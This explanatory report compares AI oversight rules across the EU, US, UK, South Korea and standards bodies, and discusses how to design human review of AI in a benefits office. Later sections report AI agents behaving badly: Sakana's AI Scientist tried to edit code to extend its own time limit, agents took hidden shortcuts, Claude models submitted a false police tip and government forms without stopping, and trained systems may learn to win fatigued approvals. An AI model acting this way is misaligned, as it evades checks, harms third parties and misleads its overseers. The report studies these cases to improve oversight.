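An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific system after concluding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver must be recertified every year. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. If it has no active waivers, it must say so publicly.

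Agencies' own policies differ in how freely they allow waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reports. At the Department of Homeland Security, an updated policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, even its bans on certain uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, which cites experts alarmed by this power. The department cannot relax OMB's conditions through an internal policy, so waiving one of the minimum practices should still require the written risk assessment and the public summary. Those conditions do not protect rules that exist only in the department's directive.

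### What agencies reported after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. FedScoop, a news outlet covering US government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

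These are agencies' own accounts, and a completed training course or impact assessment does not show that anyone catches errors. Reclassification is harder to interpret. Some agencies may have been correcting an initial list that labelled too many uses high-impact, but removing a label also takes much less work than training staff, and the minimum practices no longer apply to that use. The published summaries of these reclassification decisions are therefore the best place for an outsider to start.

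Staffing may explain some of the difficulty. In an earlier survey of agencies' plans, FedScoop found that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, said funding and staffing pressures extended beyond its AI work. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

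One official's remark does not show that the department has broken any rule. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight, but a person need not approve every output. Staff could check a sample, or review only the refusals. But if a department cannot afford suitable oversight for a high-impact use, it must stop that use or justify a waiver. The memo provides no extra funding for oversight.

### US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

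M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. For autonomous weapons, OMB refers agencies to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The details below come from the January 2023 version, so weapons programme staff should check for later changes.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a ship's defences may have seconds to intercept incoming missiles, while the crew of a loitering drone may have an hour to decide.

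Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, first before formal development and again before fielding. The first review considers whether the planned design will allow enough human judgement. If not, the department can change the design before spending most of the money. By the second review, the weapon should have passed realistic tests, and its users should have access to adequate training and procedures. Some systems are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the weapon must still undergo legal review.

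The directive still applies after the weapons are fielded. People who authorise, direct or operate them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

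The directive links design-stage review to ongoing oversight more clearly than any of the other frameworks, because reviewers must consider the commander's future decisions before anyone builds the weapon. A civilian agency could do the same by asking how many claims each caseworker will handle and what she will see on the screen before it buys a scoring tool. However, the directive sets no staffing ratio. The tests are meant to show that the weapon works as commanders and operators intend, and they do not necessarily measure how often an operator notices a wrong target.

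### California's definition of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written rules on automated decision-making technology for businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act covers for-profit companies above certain thresholds for revenue or personal data, so the rules would not bind a public benefits office. Covered companies that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or healthcare, must comply from 1 January 2027.

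The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

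This definition gives an employer more guidance than the AI Act's phrase "necessary support". It also covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's score fails the definition's second test if the application contains relevant information. A recruiter who must follow the score fails the third test.

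Neither the list nor the AI Act includes time as a requirement. But a recruiter with about a minute per application could hardly analyse a CV, a cover letter and references, so a regulator could reasonably argue that she fails the second test.

If the technology falls under the rules, the business must assess the risks before using it, inform people in advance and explain the decision on request. It must usually also let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of systems they already used before 2026.

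A company with real human involvement avoids these duties, although it may still need a risk assessment for another reason, such as its use of sensitive data. This gives companies an incentive to review carefully, or just to claim that they do, so the regulator will have to check what reviewers actually do.

### The United Kingdom's move from prohibition to safeguards

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO found evidence that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The findings do not show how common this mistake is across the economy, but they are a good reason not to accept an organisation's own description of its oversight, whether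 in California or in a US agency.

As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's general prohibition on solely automated decisions, which it had inherited from Article 22 of the GDPR. Organisations may now make most such decisions by default, provided the decisions do not rely on special categories of data, such as health data. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

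A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the government can define further in regulations. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, critics find the new framework ambiguous and think it encourages token human involvement. For example, an employer might hope to avoid the safeguards by having a manager click "confirm" on every rejection. But the Act now permits many fully automated decisions, so the employer has less reason to do this. It can automate openly and provide a way to challenge the result.

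Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that the ICO began consulting on draft guidance about these rules on 31 March 2026. It describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". In the benefits office example, this protection depends on claimants noticing errors and complaining. Some of the 12 people with wrong scores each day would do so, but someone who was overpaid might not, and someone in hardship might lack the time or confidence.

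### New York City, Colorado and South Korea

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias no more than a year before it is used. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores across sex, race and ethnicity, so it can reveal a pattern that a recruiter would not see in individual applications. But the law places no duties on the people who oversee the tool. It applies only when the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, so an employer that gives the score little weight needs no audit.

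Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text required organisations using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It did not require a trained overseer for each system. The law has been politically contested since it passed, so organisations should check for amendments before planning around these duties.

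Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, businesses must check in advance whether their AI is "high-impact", a category that includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and decisions about public services. If it is, they must arrange for people to manage and supervise it, prepare a risk management plan and document their safety measures. They need only make an effort to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights beforehand. The Act is closer to the EU's approach than the New York law is because it requires human supervision during use, but the Act itself sets no standard for the supervisors' training or workload.

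### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Among other things, it recommends that organisations define who does what in overseeing AI, assess whether operators are proficient, define, assess and document their oversight processes, and take account of the resources needed to manage risks. A benefits office could use this as a checklist, but would have to decide for itself what counts as proficient or how many caseworkers are enough.

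ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. The standard is voluntary, but an organisation must meet its requirements to be certified. These include providing the necessary resources, ensuring that staff are competent, assessing the impact of AI systems and conducting internal audits. An auditor might ask to see the training records and staffing plan for the eligibility tool. The certificate covers the management system, so it is not evidence that caseworkers catch a particular share of errors.

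A third standard, the draft ISO/IEC 42105, deals specifically with human oversight. Work on it began in August 2023, and the public could comment on the draft until 16 February 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's listing, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). As guidance, it would advise organisations rather than set requirements for certification.

Voluntary standards can gain legal force in other ways. If a benefits office writes ISO/IEC 42001 into its contract with a provider, the provider can breach the contract by ignoring the standard. Legislators can also refer to standards in laws, as Colorado did in 2024 when it adopted the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for an organisation's risk management.

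### The frameworks compared

In this table, "no" means the framework does not expressly require the item. Other laws, such as employment or data protection law, may still require it.

| Framework | Whom it binds | Review before use | Named overseer | Training | Time or money | Proof that oversight works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, under the Act's other articles | Deployer must assign people | Yes | "Necessary support", undefined | No |
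| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Yes, with peer review from level II | No, but a senior official is responsible for the system | Yes, depending on level | Only for peer review, in guidance | No, but 2024 proposals included override records |
| US M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Yes | No, but someone must sign for the risk | Yes, periodic | No | Partly, through assessment of operators |
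| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Defense Department | Yes, usually twice | By role: commanders and operators | Yes | No | Partly, through realistic tests before fielding |
| California's rules | Larger businesses making significant decisions | Risk assessment | No | No, but a reviewer must understand the output | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Bias audit | No | No | No | No |
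| Colorado's AI law (2024 text) | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Impact assessment | No | No | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations taking significant automated decisions | No | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses with high-impact AI | Check of whether AI is high-impact | Human supervision, but no named person | No | No | No, but they must document safety measures |
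| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary | Advised | Advises clear roles | Advised | Advises considering resources | Advises assessing oversight processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless by contract or for certification | Impact assessment | Requires assigned responsibilities | Requires competence | Requires necessary resources | Audits of the management system |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Nobody; guidance | No | No | No | No | No |

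An employer that scores job applicants in New York, Los Angeles and Berlin could face several of these rules at once. For New York, it would need a yearly bias audit if the score carries enough weight. In California, it would need either reviewers who meet the three tests or a process that complies with the rules on automated decisions. In Germany, it would also have to assign competent overseers from December 2027 if the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to its system by then. Recruiters who read each application and can depart from the score would help the employer meet the Californian and German duties, but it would still have to work out how many it needs.

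## Reviewing a system before release so that someone can oversee it later

A caseworker can correct a wrong score only if something on her screen or in the file reveals the mistake, and before release the provider decides much of what she will see. A review that checks only the software's accuracy can therefore approve a system that nobody can oversee. The steps below follow the EU AI Act's requirements, except for the trial at the end.

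| Step | Document that results | What an overseer needs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended purpose | Statement of purpose in the technical documentation | Which uses and which claimants the tests covered |
| Foreseeable misuse | Risk management file | Which shortcuts to avoid |
| Remaining risks | Test results, with the provider's reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Which outputs are most often wrong |
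| Oversight measures | Assessment of the measures needed | A tool or procedure for each remaining risk |
| Instructions for use | The instructions themselves | What to check, and how to override or stop the system |
| Trial with overseers | Trial report | Evidence that people like her can do the job in the time available |

### From the intended purpose to a trial

The provider of the benefits office's tool might state the tool's purpose as estimating new applicants' eligibility for housing support, with a caseworker making the decision. A vaguer purpose, such as "supporting benefits administration", would attract more customers, but a caseworker could not tell from it whether she was using the scores for something nobody had tested.

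Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises in its guide to human oversight that risk management should cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Examples include using the scores to pick claimants for fraud investigations and approving scores in bulk when busy. The provider could discover bulk approval by watching a few caseworkers at work.

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose 80 of the office's 400 daily claims come from self-employed people, and these claims receive eight of the 12 wrong scores. The error rate is 10% for self-employed people and 1.25% for everyone else, a difference that the overall rate of 3% does not show. A lone overseer who knows this can spend three minutes on each self-employed claim, instead of 63 seconds,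 and have 34 seconds for each of the others.

Oversight measures should address the risks that remain. A stop button does little about errors on claims from self-employed people, but a screen showing the claimant's latest accounts beside the score might help. For a system that grants aid, AESIA suggests giving applicants a plain-language explanation of why they were refused and what would have changed the result. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, which shows staff deliberate mistakes to test whether they trust the system too much.

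The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that create risks and the oversight measures. They need not include how long a proper check takes, so a buyer should ask. For example, following an instruction to compare a self-employed claimant's accounts with their declared income before refusing the claim might take four minutes.

The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they set in advance, but it does not expressly require them to include overseers in those tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre expects technical standards to fill this gap. According to its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, these standards should define how to test whether oversight measures reduce risk, "involving natural persons as required". AESIA also expects deployers to run their own acceptance tests.

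A useful trial would give the office's caseworkers old claims with known outcomes, at their normal daily pace. The organisers would count the errors the caseworkers missed and the correct scores they changed. One day's 12 errors would be too few to distinguish a caseworker who usually catches half of them from one who catches three-quarters, so the trial needs several days' worth of claims.

### Conformity assessment, and when the provider assesses itself

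Before release, somebody must confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the provision published as the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of nearly all Annex III systems do this themselves, through a procedure called internal control. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* uses a system for granting aid as its example, so the benefits tool would follow the same route. The provider:

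- checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
- examines the technical documentation to see whether the system complies, with tests where necessary
- verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation.

AESIA explains that the system has passed once the provider has completed these steps. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and must show its records to the market surveillance authority on request. Nobody outside the company has to look at the oversight measures before caseworkers start using them.

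Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess compliance. Their providers must use one unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications, in which case they can choose internal control instead. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which may involve a notified body.

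A notified body can demand more evidence, obtain the training data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. AESIA says this kind of review takes six to 12 months on average for medical devices in Spain, and that the average has been reaching 18. Requiring it for every CV-sorting tool would probably create a long queue, which is a fair argument for internal control.

The argument against self-assessment is that providers may not know how to judge their own systems. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Riehle, in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises the agency's conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient because providers lack knowledge and may do only the minimum to comply. Interviews cannot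 show how often this leads to unsafe systems. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to other Annex III uses, and must consider how well internal control works when it does so.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must do their own review before first using a system. *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this duty to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The benefits office must therefore do an assessment, but an ordinary employer with a CV-sorting tool does not have to.

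The office must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This is the only time before use that the Act requires a deployer to write down its oversight arrangements. A good description would state how many caseworkers will check how many claims, but Article 27 does not expressly require those figures.

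In a notice from 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invited comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to complete the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority. They do not need the authority's approval to start using the system.

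The Commission's research directorate had already published a more detailed method in May. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is written for researchers seeking EU funding and is not official guidance on the Act. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). They consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair. They do not combine the ratings into one score. If the benefits tool posed a high risk of discrimination against some claimants and a low risk to privacy, an average of "medium" would hide the discrimination risk, which overseers most need to know about.

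Mantelero also warns against relying on the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing, because in practice these assessments cover other rights only to a limited extent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, lets deployers copy relevant parts of that assessment into the new one. This saves work where the two overlap, but an office that copies most of its answers may also neglect those other rights.

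Critics doubt that the exercise will change much. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, describes it as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce it to a checklist "inherently dangerous". There are also very few suitable experts, Mantelero says in APDCAT's *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, an interview by the Catalan data protection authority. He suggests that data protection officers could do the work with the right training.

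### Which changes force a new review

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with the same deployer. AESIA gives an unplanned change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

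The deployer must update its impact assessment whenever it considers that any required element has changed or gone out of date.

| Change | New conformity assessment? | Update to the rights assessment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider replaces the software architecture without having planned to | Yes, if it may affect compliance | If the office's answers change |
| System keeps learning within documented limits | No | If the office's answers change |
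| Office uses the scores to select fraud investigations | Probably, because the purpose changes | Yes |
| Claims arrive from groups that the office had not expected | No | Yes |
| Office cuts its overseers from five to two | No | Yes, if its description of oversight no longer holds |

The last change could do more damage than a new software version because it cuts the time for each claim from about five minutes to two. Yet the office would only have to revise a form, and the trial results would be based on a workload that no longer exists.

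If the office makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment. Since July, the original provider has had an explicit duty to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", supply documentation and give technical access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

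### Testing compliance with a checklist or with people

An auditor can check whether a system meets the oversight requirements of Article 14 by inspecting the arrangements or by testing whether they work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. It is a position paper, so it identifies difficulties but does not measure how well either approach performs.

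A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. This takes little work, and an auditor can use similar questions in many organisations. But the benefits office could answer yes to all three while giving its caseworker 63 seconds per claim. A question about time would help, but auditors could keep adding questions about skills, shift lengths and screen layouts and never finish the list.

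In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether these overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving half the caseworkers in a benefits office an explanation with each score. These tests provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from a hospital may not apply well to a benefits office, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

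Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Researchers can count missed errors only if they know the right answers, and fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. An overseer's understanding of the system's limits is also hard to measure. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation invents afterwards. Deciding what counts as a pass before the test would remove much of that danger.

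They suggest combining the approaches by running an empirical test where a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for the caseworker with 63 seconds. The severity of possible harm would be a better reason to test with people, so a benefits office should run the test even if its paperwork looks perfect.

### How the United States reviews AI medical devices

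The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects tests with people for some AI products. A hypothetical example is a tool that marks suspected nodules on lung scans for a radiologist to accept or dismiss. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

FDA reviewers examine a radiology tool's intended use, its labelling and its performance on test scans, and consider whether those scans resemble those of future patients. Where mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm, the agency's 2016 guidance on usability recommends tests with at least 15 people from each group of users. For detection tools, the agency often expects a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. This measures something close to oversight,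 because radiologists who accept the software's false marks will do badly. But the participants know that researchers are studying them, and the scans usually contain far more disease than radiologists see in a normal day's work.

Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a "predetermined change control plan" describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the tool for a new brand of scanner and release the update without a new application if the tool still finds at least 90% of nodules in a fixed set of scans. An update that meets this threshold could still double the number of false marks and wear out the radiologists' patience, so the plan should limit false marks too.

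The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly, except that the provider of a benefits tool under internal control approves its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the plan for the lung tool.

The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. The hospital decides whether to test the tool on its own patients, how many scans each radiologist reads and whether they see the marks before forming an opinion. The radiologist decides whether to accept a mark and how hard to look for nodules that the software missed. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but a missed nodule may be discovered a year later and look like the radiologist's mistake.

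Some software avoids FDA review because a clinician can check it. Under a 2016 US law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The EU's AI Act makes no such exception for systems that a person checks. The American exemption makes sense only if clinicians have time to check the software, and the FDA does not control whether they do.

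### Green's case for proof before adoption

Ben Green, an American policy scholar, argues for much stricter review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising that staff may depart from the algorithm, and requiring "meaningful" human input.

All three assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from earlier research that they often cannot, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the difference. The policies may then legitimise a flawed algorithm and shift blame for its failures from the officials who chose it to the caseworker.

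Green therefore wants to move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the benefits office, before the tool scored any real claims, managers would have to show that caseworkers catch enough errors.

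Evidence of people failing in other settings does not prove that these caseworkers would fail with this tool, but this objection supports Green's demand for a test. A more serious objection is that a small town may be unable to pay for a study, and Langer and colleagues doubt that results transfer easily between settings. Still, several towns using the same tool for similar claims could share one trial, then each check that its workload and staff are comparable to those in the trial.

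Supporters of faster adoption might add that delay also harms people if the existing process is worse. If caseworkers get 6% of claims wrong on their own, a tool with imperfect oversight could still be an improvement. The trial should therefore compare caseworkers' results with and without the tool, rather than require caseworkers to catch every error.

The hardest objection to answer is that trials before release miss how work changes later. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and the software later spread through American clinics. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with it and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so it brought no benefit in ordinary use. The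 study was observational and the software was much older than today's AI, but it shows that approval before release can be a poor guide to results in the clinic.

Having researchers watch the caseworkers weakens a successful trial as evidence more than a failed one. Caseworkers who miss most errors while being watched will probably not do better in their ordinary work, so a failed trial is a good reason not to release the tool. A pass should apply only to the conditions in the trial. If each caseworker checked 80 claims a day, the office could make its approval lapse when the daily load rises above 80 or when it receives a new version of the tool.

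## Choosing how closely people will check the system in use

Once the benefits tool has passed its trial, the office must decide which outputs its caseworkers will check, and when. Caseworkers can approve every output before it takes effect, respond to alerts, watch the system continuously or review its work afterwards. Most organisations will need a mix of these, because a check that suits a refusal of housing support would waste time on a change of address.

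| Form of oversight | Main advantage | Cost in attention | How it usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving every output | Nothing takes effect without a person | Rises with every output | People approve without reading |
| Responding to alerts | People spend their time on doubtful cases | Low between alerts | Some errors raise no alert, or too many alerts arrive |
| Continuous monitoring | People may notice problems that nobody predicted | Constant, even when nothing happens | Attention drifts |
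| Reviewing afterwards | Reviewers can take their time and compare cases | Limited and easy to schedule | The harm may already have happened |

### The four forms in the benefits office

Approval suits decisions that are few and serious. If a caseworker is ill, her claims wait instead of going out unchecked. But the office has to pay caseworkers to check all 400 claims each day, though only 12 have wrong scores. Failed checks are also hard to detect, because the log shows that a person approved each claim whether or not she read it.

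The office could use alerts to flag only the 80 daily claims from self-employed people, which contain eight of the 12 errors. A lone overseer would have more than five minutes for each claim instead of 63 seconds, but the other four errors would go through unseen. Flagging more claims would catch some of those four, but it would leave her less time for each claim, down to about a minute if every claim were flagged.

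Alerts are also reliable only if the system cannot change what triggers them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test of the "AI Scientist", a research tool from Sakana AI. The tool is an AI agent, meaning that it carries out a series of actions by itself towards a goal. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An alert tied to that limit might never have gone off.

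Continuous monitoring can reveal patterns that no single file shows. An overseer watching the day's totals might see refusals double within an hour and halt the system before any letters go out. On most days, though, she would see nothing of interest, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention applies to her as well as to plant operators. If the system is an agent, she may instead have too much to watch. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

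Only review after the fact lets people spend as long as a case needs. If the office pulls 40 files a week and spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that examines agents' outputs and logs after each run. Some tasks looked complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A quick approval of the final result would probably have missed this. But reviewers need detailed logs, and they see the output only after it has taken effect.

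### The draft European standard on oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on these choices, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The contents list and scope are free to read, and DIN sells the full draft from €105.20. The British standards body BSI also has a page titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, with an option to read the draft and comment on it, which may be worth trying before paying.

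The DIN contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no heading for approving every output, although a section on biometric systems covers ways to prevent people from using unreviewed matches. Other headings cover the reaction timeframe, overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and limits to the remaining risk when a provider leaves measures to the deployer. The contents list alone is not enough to design oversight from, because headings do not show how strict the requirements are.

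The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI. The benefits office would therefore encounter it mostly through the provider's instructions for use. The text could still change, and providers will gain a presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists the finished standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry. If that procedure covers this draft, publication could come fairly quickly. Until the standards arrive, providers can use the free guideline that Spain's AESIA wrote to fill the gap.

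### Comparing the time before harm with the time a person needs

A person can prevent a harm during use only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before the harm occurs

The time to notice a problem includes any wait before somebody looks. The time of harm should be when the damage becomes hard to undo, which can be well after the system produces its output. The figures below are invented, but an office could measure its own.

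| Situation | Time before harm | Time people need | What would work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusal, with the claimant's rent due in ten days | Ten days | Up to seven days until the weekly review, then two to correct the decision | Review afterwards, if reviewers can reverse decisions |
| Wrong scores at 4 pm, with payments leaving at 5 pm | One hour | 40 minutes for ten flagged claims | Alerts |
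| Agent sends claimant data to the wrong address | About a second | At least 30 seconds | Approval before sending, or a delay |
| Trading agents all react to a fall in prices | Less than a second | Minutes | Automatic limits set in advance |

The office should use the times of its slower overseers on a busy day rather than the average. If harm follows after five minutes and overseers need three on average, the arrangement will still fail whenever someone takes six.

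When people are too slow to prevent a harm, the office can delay the system's action instead of rushing them. Holding every outgoing email for ten minutes causes little disruption and gives people time to stop a harmful one. The office can also remove the system's ability to perform the action. If neither is possible, naming an overseer for that action will not protect anyone, and the decision about whether to use the system has to rest on testing and automatic limits.

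An incident in July 2026 shows what happens when an action takes effect at once and no person checks it first. Anthropic, an AI company, had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

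Nobody was watching in a way that could have stopped the tip from being submitted. Later review let Anthropic notify the police and change its training, but the tip didn't reach detectives because it was marked as spam. In a separate incident described by Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping beforehand. Telling a model to stop is evidently less reliable than blocking the action until a person approves it.

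### An agent that asks for approval 120 times an hour

Suppose the benefits office adds an AI agent that updates records, requests missing documents and writes to claimants. If it asks a caseworker for approval 120 times an hour, she has 30 seconds for each request, provided she does nothing else.

A proper check might take her 60 seconds, twice what she has: ten to read the request, 25 to open the record, 20 to work out what the action would change and five to respond. The agent cannot act until she answers, so a slow check does not itself let harm through, but 60 requests an hour go unanswered, and after a seven-hour day 420 are waiting. She can clear them only by approving requests she has not checked, and her manager will probably be pleased that the work is moving quickly.

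A second caseworker would allow 60 seconds per request, with no time left for breaks or difficult requests. The office would be paying two people to supervise one agent, so it has good reason to ask whether all 120 requests need human review.

### How agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. The user wants the task finished, but must also authorise the agent's steps, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them.

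Overseers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Overseers' own skills may also fade over months, as Bainbridge warned.

The paper's most worrying suggestion is that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired overseers approve confident summaries and oversimplified plans, a system trained on those approvals may learn to produce more of them.

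This position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how much damage agents do. It makes a strong case that approval fatigue occurs, because decades of research on automation and the arithmetic of 30-second checks both strongly support it. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential effect and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often across a long plan. Adaptation also may not help, because a caseworker with 30 seconds per request may adapt by clicking through requests faster.

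Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no screen design will eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

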